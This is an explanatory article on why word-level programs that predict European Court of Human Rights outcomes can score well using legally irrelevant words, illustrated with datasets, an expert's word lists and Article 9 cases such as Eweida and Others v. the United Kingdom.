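# Why a word-level predictor can look accurate on legal cases while relying on words with no legal content

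## How programs predict court outcomes from words

Legal judgment prediction uses a computer to predict the outcome of a court case from a text about the case. As Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues recount in *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (2016), Lawlor surmised in 1963 that computers would one day predict what judges decide, and political scientists and economists spent the following decades predicting judges' votes from information other than text, such as the gravity of a crime or a judge's policy preferences. Much of the later work on English texts concerns the European Court of Human Rights, which publishes its judgments in a free database, HUDOC, and sets them out in a fixed order of sections that a program can easily separate.

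The simplest programs for predicting court outcomes are word-level predictors. They use counts of single words or short word sequences, regardless of the argument in which the words appear. Such programs have scored well, in part by using words that have no legal content. Their success with these words depends on the court's procedure as much as on the mathematics, because the procedure determines which texts exist and who writes them.

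### From complaint to judgment

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty that now binds 46 states. Nearly all complaints, called applications, come from individuals. The court's public guide, *The ECHR in 50 questions* (2021), describes two main stages. At the admissibility stage, the court decides whether it may examine the complaint. Applicants must first have taken their case through their own country's courts, up to the highest level open to them, and must apply within four months of the last decision. They must also be victims of the alleged violation themselves and have suffered a significant disadvantage. At the merits stage, the court decides whether the complaint is justified.

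In practice, the admissibility and merits stages overlap. The court can reject an application as "manifestly ill-founded", for example because there was clearly no violation. Its *Practical Guide on Admissibility Criteria* (2026) lists this ground under inadmissibility based on the merits. When an application is not rejected, the court now usually examines admissibility and merits together.

At the European Court of Human Rights, a single judge rejects plainly inadmissible applications. A Committee of three judges takes cases that settled case law already covers, a Chamber of seven takes most of the others, and a Grand Chamber of seventeen sits only in exceptional cases. According to the court's *Analysis of statistics 2025* (2026), it disposed of 38,573 applications in 2025, declaring 74.1% inadmissible and deciding 7,011 (18.2%) by judgment. Those 7,011 applications produced only 914 judgments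 because the court joins similar complaints. Most applications therefore failed, but 816 of the 914 judgments, nearly nine in ten, found at least one violation, according to the Council of Europe's *The European Court of Human Rights publishes its annual report*.

The court rules separately on each article of the Convention that it examines. Someone who complains of a police beating and an unfair trial may win under Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, but lose under Article 6, which protects the right to a fair trial. The court may also leave an alleged violation undecided if it overlaps with one already dealt with.

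### Who writes the facts, and when

Rule 74 of the *Rules of Court* (2025) requires a judgment to include the facts of the case, a summary of the parties' submissions, the reasons in law, and the operative provisions, which state the outcome. Prediction programs usually take the facts as their input, because the reasons and the operative provisions would reveal the outcome.

Applicants write their own account of the facts on the application form, but researchers cannot readily get those forms. They work from the version in the published judgment, which the court's Registry writes. The Registry is a permanent staff of about 640 that includes lawyers, administrators and translators. *Inside the Court*, a book chapter that draws on interviews from 2014 and 2015, describes how judgments are drafted. Before a Chamber deliberates, its judges receive a file that already contains a draft judgment.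 They discuss it and take a preliminary vote, and the clerks then revise the draft, usually without a second deliberation. In the Grand Chamber, the clerks write the draft only after the judges' first deliberation.

The facts section is finalized after the judges have decided, so its wording can reveal the outcome. Aletras and colleagues acknowledged this possibility. They treated the published facts as a rough substitute for the applications, reasoning that the court mostly defers to what national courts have established and that the parties seldom dispute the court's account of the facts.

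### From text to prediction

A word-level predictor first turns each text into a row of numbers. The programmer chooses a vocabulary of, say, 2,000 words, and the program counts how many times each word occurs in the text, often dividing the counts by the text's length so that long cases do not dominate. This representation is called a "bag of words" because it discards grammar and word order. "The police beat the applicant" and "the applicant beat the police" give identical counts. Adding short sequences of words to the vocabulary restores a little of the order, since "police beat" occurs only in the first sentence. A sequence of N words is called an N-gram.

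A linear classifier gives every word in the vocabulary a weight and adds up the results:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ

Here x₁ to xₘ are the counts, w₁ to wₘ are the weights and b is a constant. The program predicts a violation if the score is above zero and no violation otherwise. In an invented case, the facts contain "bruises", "detained", "prosecutor" and "dismissed" once each. Their weights are +1.2, +0.3, +0.1 and −0.4, the constant is −0.5, and all other words have weight zero. The score is 0.7, so the program predicts a violation. Without "bruises", the score drops to −0.5 and the program predicts no violation.

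A training algorithm, usually a support vector machine (SVM) in this field, sets these weights using past cases with known outcomes. The SVM finds weights that put the violation cases on one side of zero and the remaining cases on the other, with as wide a gap as possible. It allows some errors, with a penalty that the programmer sets. A large positive weight means only that the word helped to separate the training cases in the positive direction.

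A decision tree uses the same counts differently. It applies a series of tests to a text, each about one word, and each result determines the next test. For the first test, the training algorithm chooses the word that best separates the outcomes. In a set of 100 cases, half of them violations, a certain word might appear in 40 cases, with violations in 32 of those and in only 18 of the other 60. Predicting "violation" when the word is present and "no violation" when it is absent would get 74 of the 100 right. The algorithm then repeats the search within each of the two groups. Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, trained trees of depth three on single words. Such a tree applies at most three tests to any text and contains at most seven in total, so anyone can see which words it uses. A word's effect in a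 tree can depend on which other words are present, whereas in a linear classifier each occurrence of a word adds the same amount.

A neural model such as LEGAL-BERT represents each word as a list of numbers that changes with the surrounding words, so "beat" can count differently in the two sentences about the police and the applicant. LEGAL-BERT is a version of BERT, a general language model. According to *Adversarially Robust Neural Legal Judgement Systems* (2023), LEGAL-BERT's developers trained it on about 11.5 gigabytes of legal documents before anyone adapted it to a task such as predicting judgments.

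### Scoring the predictions

Researchers score a program on cases left out of its training data. Suppose there are 100 such cases and the court found a violation in 66 of them.

| | Court found a violation | Court found no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Program predicts a violation | 60 | 10 |
| Program predicts no violation | 6 | 24 |

Accuracy is the share of correct predictions, here 84 out of 100. Precision and recall are calculated separately for each outcome. For violations, precision is the share of predicted violations that were correct (60 of 70, or 0.86), and recall is the share of actual violations that the program predicted (60 of 66, or 0.91). The F1 score combines precision and recall as twice their product divided by their sum, which is 0.88 for violations. For the other outcome, precision is 24 of 30 and recall is 24 of 34, so F1 is 0.75. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of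 the two F1 scores, about 0.82, or 82 on a scale of 100.

A program that answers "violation" every time shows why F1 is averaged over outcomes. On these 100 cases its accuracy is 66%, but its F1 for the other outcome is zero and its macro-F1 is only about 0.40. On the court's 914 judgments of 2025, it would have reached 89% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.47. Accuracy therefore means little unless the reader knows how common each outcome was among the test cases.

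### The study of 2016

Aletras and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to predict this court's decisions from text alone. They collected 250 English-language cases under Article 3, 80 under Article 6 and 254 under Article 8, which protects private and family life, home and correspondence. For each article they kept equal numbers of violation and non-violation cases, so random guessing would be right half the time. They cut out the operative provisions, removed very common words, and counted the 2,000 most frequent sequences of one to four words in each section of the remaining text. They also grouped sequences that tended to occur in the same cases into 30 clusters they called topics.

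The researchers then trained a separate linear SVM for each article to distinguish the two outcomes. They divided the cases into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. The best inputs on average were the topics combined with the word sequences from "The circumstances of the case", the part of the facts that contains the applicant's story. These inputs gave an accuracy of 75% for Article 3, 84% for Article 6 and 78% for Article 8, an average of 79%.

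Predictions from the section on the law, which contains the parties' arguments and the court's reasons, were the least accurate, at 62%. This is less surprising given that 360 of the 584 cases had no such section. The researchers attributed the missing sections to inadmissible cases, which they had counted as non-violations, but only 292 cases were non-violations, so inadmissible cases cannot account for all of them. The samples were also so small that, under Article 6, a single case changed the accuracy by more than a percentage point.

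Because the classifier was linear, the researchers could see which topics pushed the score towards a violation and which pushed it away. A topic about enforcing domestic judgments pushed it towards a violation of Article 6, and one about long prison sentences pushed it away from a violation of Article 3. Both results matched known trends in the case law.

### Two larger datasets and four tasks

Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019), in *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*, released a dataset of about 11,500 cases with the facts as raw text, split into 7,100 for training, 1,380 for development and 2,998 for testing. The test cases date from 2014 to 2018, and the training and development cases are older. Half of the training cases have a violation, compared with 66% of the test cases.

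Always guessing the majority outcome gave a macro-F1 of 39.7 on this test set. A linear SVM that counts sequences of one to five words reached 71.8, more than thirty points higher. BERT on its own did worse than majority guessing, because it accepts only 512 word pieces at a time and the case descriptions run to about 2,500 words. Chalkidis and colleagues got around the limit with a hierarchical version that processes each paragraph of facts separately and then combines the results. It reached 82.0, so using context added about ten points to the score from counting.

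Santosh and colleagues found that 2,608 of this dataset's 3,549 training cases labeled "no violation" were inadmissible, so for most of them the label does not record a judgment on the merits. The second dataset avoids this problem because all of its cases, about 11,000, are admissible. It is part of LexGLUE, a collection of legal language tests that Chalkidis and other researchers published in 2022. The dataset records, for ten articles of the Convention, which ones the applicant alleged were violated and which ones the court found violated.

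Santosh and colleagues defined four tasks on these data, with task J on the 2019 dataset and the other three on LexGLUE. Their baseline was a hierarchical model built on LEGAL-BERT.

| Task | Input | What the program predicts | Baseline macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | Facts | Whether the court found any violation | 81.2 |
| B | Facts | Which articles the applicant alleged | 68.4 |
| A | Facts | Which articles the court found violated | 58.8 |
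| A\|B | Facts and alleged articles | Which articles the court found violated | 68.2 |

For tasks B, A and A|B, macro-F1 is an average over the ten articles, so these scores are not comparable with the score for task J. Task B is essentially recognising the subject of a complaint. For example, facts about police surveillance suggest the article on private life. Recognising the subject also helps a lot with task A, which looks like a test of judgment, because a program can do well by spotting the articles under which complaints usually succeed. Applicants alleged a violation of Article 6 in 60% of the LexGLUE training cases, and when they did, the court found one 85% of the time. When they alleged a violation of Article 14, on discrimination, the court found one only 31% of the time.

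Task A|B removes that advantage by supplying the allegations along with the facts. This matches the court's position, since the judges know what the applicant has alleged. The program must then tell justified complaints from unjustified ones. Santosh and colleagues also computed a stricter score for this task, in which the only negative examples for an article are cases where the applicant alleged a violation and the court found none. The baseline fell from 68.2 to 59.0 on that score.

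The depth-three trees could come close to the BERT-based models in macro-F1. A program that checks a text for a few single words could therefore achieve much of the measured performance.

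## When a word counts as legally relevant

Santosh and colleagues had their co-author Oana Ichim, an expert on the court, sort the predictive words from their decision trees into legally relevant words and those they call spurious. According to the paper's appendix, she used the daily vocabulary of a human rights lawyer working at the court as her reference, and counted a word as legally relevant "if, taken individually, it could be introduced into legal reasoning".

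"Taken individually" means that a word has to be legally relevant without the words around it. Ichim rejected "religious" even though lawyers write about religious freedom, because she considered "freedom" the relevant word in that phrase. "Could be introduced" means that the word needs only a possible place in an argument about whether a state violated the Convention. It does not have to settle a case or favour one side.

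Ichim applied the test alone, and Santosh and colleagues acknowledge that another expert might have divided the words differently. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much two lawyers can differ, using decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. A law professor and a doctoral candidate in law independently judged whether each of 30 three-word phrases revealed the outcome of a claim. They agreed on 22 of the phrases (73%), whereas two people who each picked half of the phrases at random would agree on about 15. The sample is small, and judging whether a phrase reveals an outcome differs from judging whether it has a place in legal reasoning, but the result is a reason not to treat one expert's list as definitive.

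### The rejected words

Ichim rejected 43 different words across the four tasks. The appendix lists them only by task. They can also be sorted by kind, although several would fit more than one kind.

| Kind of word | Task J | Task B | Task A | Task A\|B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas | represented, national, mr, summarised, practising, lawyer, agent, paragraph | born | | |
| Months | | | | february, march, november |
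| Function words and general words | | place, question, members | could, also, one, within, due, second, certain | first, one, would, carried, head, group, provided, seen, service |
| Procedure and reporting | | hearing, adjourned, investigation, noted, alleged | hearing, investigation, stated | investigation, submitted, letter, published |
| Subject of the case | | detained | arrested, detained | religious, damage |

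The words for task J come mostly from stock sentences. Many case descriptions open with something like "Mr X, a Ukrainian national, was represented by Ms Y, a lawyer practising in Kyiv", which would account for five of the eight words. Few lawyers would object to rejecting these words, or the names of months. The time between two dates can decide whether a trial took too long, but "november" alone does not give a length of time.

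Other words are hard to judge without a sentence around them. "Head" could be a part of the body or the head of a department, "service" could be military service or the delivery of a document, and "carried" probably comes from "carried out". Ichim judged the words from a list, without that context. The appendix does not list the words she accepted, which makes it harder to tell what she counted as legally relevant.

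### Legal vocabulary, subject words and forbidden grounds

Ichim does not count a word as legally relevant just because it belongs to legal vocabulary. She rejected "hearing", "adjourned" and "alleged", though lawyers at the court use them all the time. Article 6 of the Convention entitles people to "a fair and public hearing within a reasonable time", but the word "hearing" alone does not show whether the hearing was fair, public or prompt. "Investigation" is harder to classify. States have a duty to investigate suspicious deaths and credible complaints of ill-treatment, and failing to do so can itself violate the Convention. But the word appears both in cases where the police investigated thoroughly and in cases where they did nothing useful. By contrast, Ichim named the ordinary words "tolerance" and "pluralism" as criteria that the court applies under Article 9, which protects freedom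 of thought, conscience and religion.

A word can also be legally relevant and still predict outcomes for a reason unrelated to the law. Aletras and colleagues found that one of the topics most predictive of a violation of Article 8 was made up of fragments of the article itself, such as "law democratic society" and "interest national security". These come from the clause that sets out when a state may interfere with private life. Lawyers use this language in legal reasoning, but the clause reads the same in every judgment that quotes it, whichever side wins, so its presence cannot be a reason for finding a violation.

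A word doesn't count as legally relevant just because it indicates the subject of a case, even though that helps a program predict the outcome. In the 9,000 LexGLUE training cases, applicants alleged a violation of Article 5, on liberty and security, 18% of the time, and the court found a violation in 81% of those cases. Applicants alleged a violation of Article 9 in only 81 cases, and the court found a violation in 40 of them. A program that takes "detained" as a sign of Article 5 and "religious" as a sign of Article 9 can make a rough forecast for each without any information about what the state did wrong.

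Santosh and colleagues distinguish text that has no legal bearing from information that a court must not use to decide a case, such as the race of an accused person. They put nationality in the second group. A program that relies on either "november" or nationality is likely to make mistakes, but relying on nationality may also lead it to treat people unequally.

A forbidden ground of discrimination can still be legally relevant. A court has to discuss nationality when someone complains of nationality discrimination, and whether a person is a foreigner matters in immigration law. In the 2016 study, a topic containing "alien", "residence permit", "deportation" and "netherlands" predicted no violation of Article 8. In such a case, "alien" describes a legal status that the court has to consider, though the court still may not favour one nationality over another. The rejected word "national",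 however, does not identify any nationality once a program has separated it from "Ukrainian". The lists contain no country names, perhaps because Santosh and colleagues dealt with the respondent state separately, using information about each case rather than its vocabulary.

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without a causal link. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed the machine-learning literature and found that few papers relied on that definition. Researchers instead called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, was harmful, or was one a human would not use. Ichim's test combines relevance with what a human would use, since it takes a lawyer's vocabulary as the standard. The objection to nationality is about harm, and it would stand even if nationality predicted outcomes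 reliably in every new set of cases.

### Six words from the 2016 study

Lawyers had objected to particular predictive words before Ichim drew up her lists. In *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, Pasquale and Cashwell (2018) criticised the 2016 study partly for the words in its Article 8 topics. They were not surprised that "burial", "attack" and "died" predicted violations, and considered these words properly predictive to some extent, but they could see no similar reason for "result" to be predictive.

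The words "son" and "russian" worried them because Aletras had suggested using such a program to decide which complaints the court should take first. They argued that, all else being equal, the program might put sons ahead of daughters and Russians ahead of Poles. This would be "a clear legal mistake" if the new cases lacked whatever had made those words predictive in the old ones.

All six words belong to one topic, which Aletras and colleagues labelled "Death and military action". It had the largest positive weight of any topic for Article 8. The classifier weighted the topic as a whole, so we can't tell from that weight whether "son" or "russian" had any effect apart from the other words. The topic also contains "military", "relative", "deceased" and "district prosecutor", which suggests complaints by relatives of people who died in military operations in Russia. In those cases "son" would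 often refer to the victim, and "russian" might describe the army or the government rather than the applicant.

This makes the topic easier to understand, but the danger that Pasquale and Cashwell described remains. Suppose a father complains that the authorities closed his son's Russian-language school. His complaint has nothing to do with military deaths, but it shares two words with the topic, and those words could raise its score.

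Pasquale and Cashwell also used a looser standard than Ichim. "Died" and "attack" describe serious events that could involve a violation, but neither word shows whether a state failed to respect someone's private or family life. Ichim rejected even "arrested" and "detained", which describe acts of the state, so she would probably have rejected "died" and "attack" too.

### "Detained" and "freedom"

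Ichim's rejection of "detained" for tasks B and A is the hardest to reconcile with the wording of the test. The court can find that a detention violated Article 5 only if there was a detention, and the article uses the words "arrested or detained", so the word clearly could be introduced into legal reasoning.

Her reason may be the one she gave for "religious", which she wrote "says nothing about the content of a norm" when taken individually. Requiring a word to indicate the content of a norm is stricter than requiring that it could have a place in an argument. "Detained" shows that Article 5 may apply, but it does not help the court with what it has to decide, which is whether the detention was lawful.

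Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer a more exact way to describe words like this. They define two probabilities for a word and a label, where the label is the correct answer for a text:

- Probability of necessity: in a text that has both the word and the label, the chance that the label would change if another word took its place.
- Probability of sufficiency: in a text that has neither, the chance that adding the word would produce the label.

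The name of a director in a film review has low necessity and low sufficiency, because changing it does not make the review more or less favourable. The word "not" has high necessity in a sentence like "The differential will not grow", because whether the sentence contradicts an earlier statement depends on it. Its sufficiency is low, because adding "not" to a sentence does not always produce a contradiction. Joshi and colleagues define a word's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency, which makes both the director's name and "not" spurious. But they want a model to ignore only the name. A model that ignored "not" could not do the task, and in their experiments, removing necessary features like this from a model's internal representation significantly reduced its performance.

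"Represented" is like the director's name, because whether the facts mention a lawyer in their opening sentence makes no difference to whether the state violated the Convention. "Detained" is like "not", because detention is necessary for a finding of unlawful detention but far from sufficient. Discouraging a model from using "detained" could therefore deprive it of useful information, while discouraging it from using "represented" should not.

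The facts of a case run to many paragraphs, so the same fact can appear in more than one place. If someone replaced "detained" in one sentence, a reader might still learn from another that the police held the applicant in custody or that a judge extended the detention. The violation requires the fact of detention, but it usually doesn't depend on any one word that expresses it.

Whether a word is legally relevant also depends on the article. In the 2016 study, "detained" belonged to a topic associated with no violation of Article 6. Aletras and colleagues labelled this topic "Criminal limb", meaning the part of the article that concerns criminal trials. Article 6 concerns whether the trial was fair, so detention is background. Santosh and colleagues trained separate trees for each article, but their appendix combines the rejected words into one list per task, so readers cannot tell whether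 "detained" came from the tree for Article 5 or from another one. A lawyer could reasonably accept the word for Article 5 and reject it for Article 6, but a single list cannot record both judgments.

"Freedom" poses the opposite problem, because Ichim accepted it even though the word alone does not decide a case. Articles 9, 10 and 11 all protect freedoms, so the word does not identify the article. Both sides also use it, the applicant to complain of a restriction and the government to argue that the restriction was permissible. "Freedom" is no more sufficient than "religious", since adding either word to a text would not create a violation.

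The most likely explanation is that "freedom" names what the Convention protects, while "religious" describes the area of life concerned. Ichim pointed out that restrictions related to religion can also arise under Articles 2, 3, 5 and 8. But restrictions on freedom, in a broad sense, could also arise under those articles, so the two words differ less than the appendix implies.

### The objection that no single word is a reason

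Some researchers would reject the whole exercise, on the grounds that meaning depends on how words combine. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in tasks that require understanding language, every correlation between a single word and the answer is spurious. Their example is "amazing" in film reviews. It usually accompanies praise, but it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, and a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. They define a competency problem as one in which no single feature gives any information about the label. With two possible labels, this means

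p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every i

where y is the label and xᵢ is the presence of a particular word. If predicting judgments is a problem of this kind, "freedom" is as spurious as "november", and there is nothing for a legal expert to sort.

Real collections of text do not meet this condition. Gardner and colleagues measure how far a word departs from it with the statistic

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

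where p̂ is the share of the word's occurrences that come with a given label, p₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information, and n is the number of occurrences. Take an invented word with 52% of its occurrences in violation cases, where 50% would be expected. With 100 occurrences, z is 0.4, which could easily be chance. With 10,000 occurrences it is 4, which almost certainly is not. Gardner and colleagues applied the test to about 28,000 words in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the task is to say whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. A very large number of words departed from the condition. For the "neither" label, the words with the highest values were "for" and "to". This makes it less surprising that "could", "also" and "one" turned up in trees trained on legal cases.

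Gardner and colleagues concede that using "amazing" is helpful if the goal is only to classify reviews accurately, but it becomes a problem when the goal is a machine that understands how people express opinions.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that correlations with single words are not all alike. Suppose reviewers tend to like pizza, so that in "the pizza was amazing" both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with praise. Changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses the opinion, while changing "pizza" to "movie" doesn't change it. Eisenstein also showed that it is unrealistic to expect words to carry no information. In a toy grammar where every sentence is either plain or negated, the verbs and adjectives are both uninformative only if writers negate exactly half of their positive sentences and half of their negative ones. Since almost every word will correlate with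 the label, someone who knows the subject has to decide which correlations are a threat. Santosh and colleagues gave Ichim that job for legal prediction.

The objection also rules out too much, because it applies equally to phrases. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives an example with four training texts, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word is informative. A model can still memorise the four pairs, but "very good" will then mislead it when it meets "not very good". Removing the correlations for pairs would leave those for longer phrases, and removing them for every combination up to the length of the longest text would leave nothing to learn. Similarly, the legal phrase "unlawful detention" looks more like a reason than "detention"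 does, but not in "the court found no unlawful detention".

Gardner and colleagues are right that a single word is not a legal reason, but a word does not have to be one to pass Ichim's test. Santosh and colleagues used the test to choose which words to discourage their neural models from using. The expert started from a list of words that already helped to predict outcomes and only had to pick out those a lawyer would have no use for. Failing the test does not show that a given model relies on the word, so someone still has to check. Words that pass may also predict outcomes for the wrong reason, as the quotations from Article 8 did.

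When lawyers mark the grounds for a decision themselves, they choose much longer pieces of text. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), a study of cases from the same court, one legal expert marked whole paragraphs or long unbroken passages. A second expert examined the extracts that automatic methods had selected as the basis for a model's predictions and found most of them unconvincing. Many were isolated nouns or fragments such as "stated that, based".

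## The word "religious" and the criteria applied under Article 9

"Religious" is the only rejected word for which Santosh and colleagues give Ichim's reasons. Her argument has three premises:

1. Taken alone, "religious" does not convey the content of a legal norm.
2. Complaints about religion also arise under articles other than Article 9.
3. In Article 9 cases, the court decides by criteria such as pluralism and tolerance.

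She concluded that religion is "not by itself relevant as a part of the legal reasoning".

A norm requires, permits or forbids something. The word "religious" can describe a school, a holiday or a motive, but it doesn't show what a state must do or refrain from doing. The second premise matters because the word might still point to the right norm. The third premise is the most important because it applies even when the reader already knows that a case falls under Article 9. It can also be checked against the court's case law.

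### How the court decides an Article 9 complaint

The first paragraph of Article 9 protects the freedom to manifest a religion or belief "in worship, teaching, practice and observance". The second lets states limit the manifestation of a belief under certain conditions, but never the belief itself. The court's *Guide on Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2026) explains how the court applies these conditions. The court's Registry prepares the guide, which does not bind the judges.

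The court first asks whether Article 9 covers the belief. It has never defined "religion", but it requires a conviction to reach a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance. The major world religions, pacifism and secularism meet this standard, but Pastafarianism, a parody religion, does not. In 2021 the court found that a group of Czech parents had not shown that their critical opinion of vaccination met the standard.

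The restricted act must also manifest the belief, which requires a close and direct link between the two. Applicants do not have to prove that their religion demands the act, but a religious motive alone is not enough. In 1995 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before they reached the court, refused Article 9 protection to a man whose Christian faith led him to hand out leaflets near an abortion clinic.

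If Article 9 applies, the court asks whether the state interfered with the right, for example by convicting someone, dissolving a religious organisation or refusing to register one. An interference violates Article 9 unless it meets three conditions:

- **A basis in law.** The rule must be accessible and its effects foreseeable, with safeguards against abuse.
- **A legitimate aim.** The only permitted aims are public safety, the protection of public order, health or morals, and the protection of the rights and freedoms of others. The drafters deliberately left out national security, which does appear in the equivalent lists for private life, expression and assembly.
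- **Necessity in a democratic society.** The restriction must answer a "pressing social need" and be proportionate to its aim. The state's reasons must be relevant and sufficient, and no less intrusive measure may be able to achieve the same aim.

When the court judges whether a restriction is necessary, it leaves national authorities some discretion, which it calls the margin of appreciation. The margin is usually wide in matters of religion. It narrows when a restriction affects a particularly important part of someone's identity, and widens when European states disagree about the issue or when a state has to balance competing rights.

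The court adjusts this sequence when a private company, rather than the state, restricts the applicant. It then asks whether the state's laws and courts protected the applicant well enough and struck a fair balance between the interests involved.

The word "religious" matters mainly at the start of this process. According to the guide, the court attaches no particular significance to the specific religious terms in its reasoning beyond finding that Article 9 applies. The margin of appreciation can never depend on the content of the belief. The court does consider a religion's history and particular features when it assesses a restriction, so details about a faith can matter later, but the word "religious" alone does not describe those details.

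### Pluralism on both sides

The well-known judgment in *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993) shows how the European Court applies the criteria that Ichim named. The Greek courts had convicted a Jehovah's Witness of proselytism after he called on a neighbour to talk about religion. The European Court accepted that the conviction had a basis in law and served to protect the rights of others, but it found a violation because the Greek courts had not explained what improper means he had used to persuade her.

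*Leyla Şahin v. Turkey* (2005) concerned a ban at Istanbul University that kept students who wore Islamic headscarves out of lectures and examinations. A medical student complained, and the court found no violation. It accepted that the university could consider the ban necessary to protect the rights of others and public order in a secular institution.

In *Kokkinakis*, the court treated pluralism as a reason to protect a member of a religious minority, and in *Leyla Şahin*, as one of the values that the university was entitled to defend. Pluralism and tolerance are therefore more like values that guide the assessment of necessity than conditions that a case meets or fails. They have a clear place in legal reasoning, so they pass Ichim's test, but they do not favour one side any more than "religious" does.

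### Two employees, each wearing a cross

The court decided two very similar complaints together in *Eweida and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2013). Nadia Eweida, a Coptic Christian, worked at check-in for British Airways, a private company. In 2006 she began to wear a cross openly, against the company's uniform code, and that September it sent her home without pay. She turned down an administrative job that did not require a uniform. She returned to work in February 2007, after the company changed its rules to allow the cross.

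Shirley Chaplin, also a Christian, was a nurse on a geriatric ward in a state hospital. She had worn a cross around her neck since her confirmation in 1971. After the hospital introduced V-necked tunics in 2007, her managers asked her to remove the cross. They feared a patient might pull on the chain and cause an injury, or the cross might swing into an open wound. She suggested a chain with magnetic catches that would release under tension, but the hospital still considered the loose cross a risk. It moved her to a temporary non-nursing post that ended in 2010.

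The court found a violation of Article 9 in Eweida's case by five votes to two. In Chaplin's case, it unanimously found none.

A word-level predictor given only the facts of each complaint would have little to base a prediction on. The table shows how many times each word occurs in the judgment's account of each applicant's circumstances.

| Word | Eweida (violation) | Chaplin (no violation) |
|---|---|---|
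| cross | 8 | 9 |
| Christian | 2 | 2 |
| religious | 6 | 4 |
| proportionate | 1 | 1 |
| health | 0 | 5 |
| discreet | 0 | 2 |
| pluralism | 0 | 0 |
| tolerance | 0 | 0 |

One of the nine occurrences of "cross" in Chaplin's account is in the phrase "cross infection", so both accounts mention the object eight times. In a linear classifier that uses these counts, the first three words would contribute the following difference between Eweida's score and Chaplin's:

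(8 − 9)w₁ + (2 − 2)w₂ + (6 − 4)w₃ = 2w₃ − w₁

w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights of "cross", "Christian" and "religious". The weight of "Christian" has no effect, and part of the remaining difference comes from an infection. Eweida's account is also about twice as long as Chaplin's. If the program divided the counts by length, all three words would be more frequent in Chaplin's account.

The court treated the two women alike on every point about religion. It found that each had manifested her religious belief by wearing the cross, and that each employer had interfered with her right to do so by refusing to let her keep working while she wore it visibly. It also gave considerable weight to each woman's wish to show her faith.

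The outcomes differed because of the employers' reasons. British Airways wanted to project a certain corporate image, which the court considered a legitimate aim but one the British courts had given too much weight. Eweida's cross was discreet, nothing suggested that other employees' turbans and hijabs had harmed the company's brand, and the company had been able to change its rules. The hospital wanted to protect the health and safety of patients and nurses, and the court considered this reason much weightier. It allowed the hospital a wide margin of appreciation because hospital managers were better placed than an international court to judge clinical risks.

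Some of these reasons are missing from the facts. The passage on Eweida's circumstances never mentions the company's image, which appears only in the court's reasoning. Within the facts, "discreet" occurs only in the account of Chaplin's case, in the hospital's rules on jewellery, although the court found in Eweida's favour partly because her cross was discreet. "Proportionate" occurs once in each account, where a British court or tribunal had found the employer's conduct proportionate. The European Court later rejected that conclusion for Eweida and accepted it for Chaplin.

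"Health" does separate the two accounts, and it is arguably more legally relevant than "religious" because the protection of health is one of the legitimate aims. A classifier with a negative weight for "health" could get both results right. But the word also appears when a prisoner complains that the authorities denied him medical care, where it describes the harm he suffered. It helps with this pair only because the hospital relied on health and the applicant did not.

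The judges in Eweida's case did not all reach the same result, even with the full facts and the right criteria. The two dissenters agreed with the majority's statement of the general principles and accepted that her cross was a manifestation of her belief. They disagreed with the majority about how much weight each interest deserved. They thought that British Airways had acted fairly, because it had offered her other work at no loss of pay and had reviewed its rules within months.

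### One label for four applicants

Eweida and Chaplin were two of four applicants in the same judgment. Lillian Ladele, a registrar in London, had refused for religious reasons to conduct same-sex civil partnerships. Gary McFarlane, a counsellor, had refused to commit to providing psychosexual counselling to same-sex couples. Ladele and McFarlane both lost their cases.

The datasets described earlier assign outcomes to whole judgments. *Eweida and Others* would count as a violation in the 2019 dataset's format, and as a violation of Article 9 in LexGLUE's format, even though three of the four applicants lost. The program would receive the facts about all four as a single text. "Health" would then count as a word from a violation case, although it came from the account of an applicant who lost.

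This loss of detail affects neural models as well as word-level predictors. Even a model that captured the meaning of every sentence about the hospital would have been trained to associate those sentences with a violation. To learn what distinguished Chaplin from Eweida, it would need a separate label for each applicant and each complaint. Santosh and colleagues similarly call for data on the outcomes of individual issues.

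A dataset that records only which articles the court found violated would also give the same Article 14 label to complaints the court rejected and one it did not decide. The court found a violation of Article 9 in Eweida's case, so it decided that it did not need to examine her discrimination complaint separately. It examined the other three applicants' discrimination complaints and rejected them.

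### What the subject alone predicts

The 81 Article 9 complaints make up 0.9% of the LexGLUE training cases, and 49.38% of them succeeded. A program given only the fact that a case fell under Article 9 could do no better than to predict "no violation" every time, which would be right for 41 of the 81 cases. There are so few cases that, even if they were a random sample, the underlying success rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 38% and 60%.

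A word that reveals the subject of a complaint is much more useful in task A, where the program does not receive the allegations. The court found a violation of Article 9 in only about 0.45% of the training cases. If a word identified Article 9 complaints perfectly, its presence would raise the estimated chance of an Article 9 violation from 0.45% to about 49%, but it would not help predict which of the 81 applicants should win.

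In task A|B, the program already has the allegations, so a word that only identified the subject would add nothing. Yet "religious" appears on the list of rejected words for this task alone, so it must have helped a decision tree separate successful complaints from unsuccessful ones under at least one article. Santosh and colleagues do not report which article, or whether the word predicted a violation or the absence of one.

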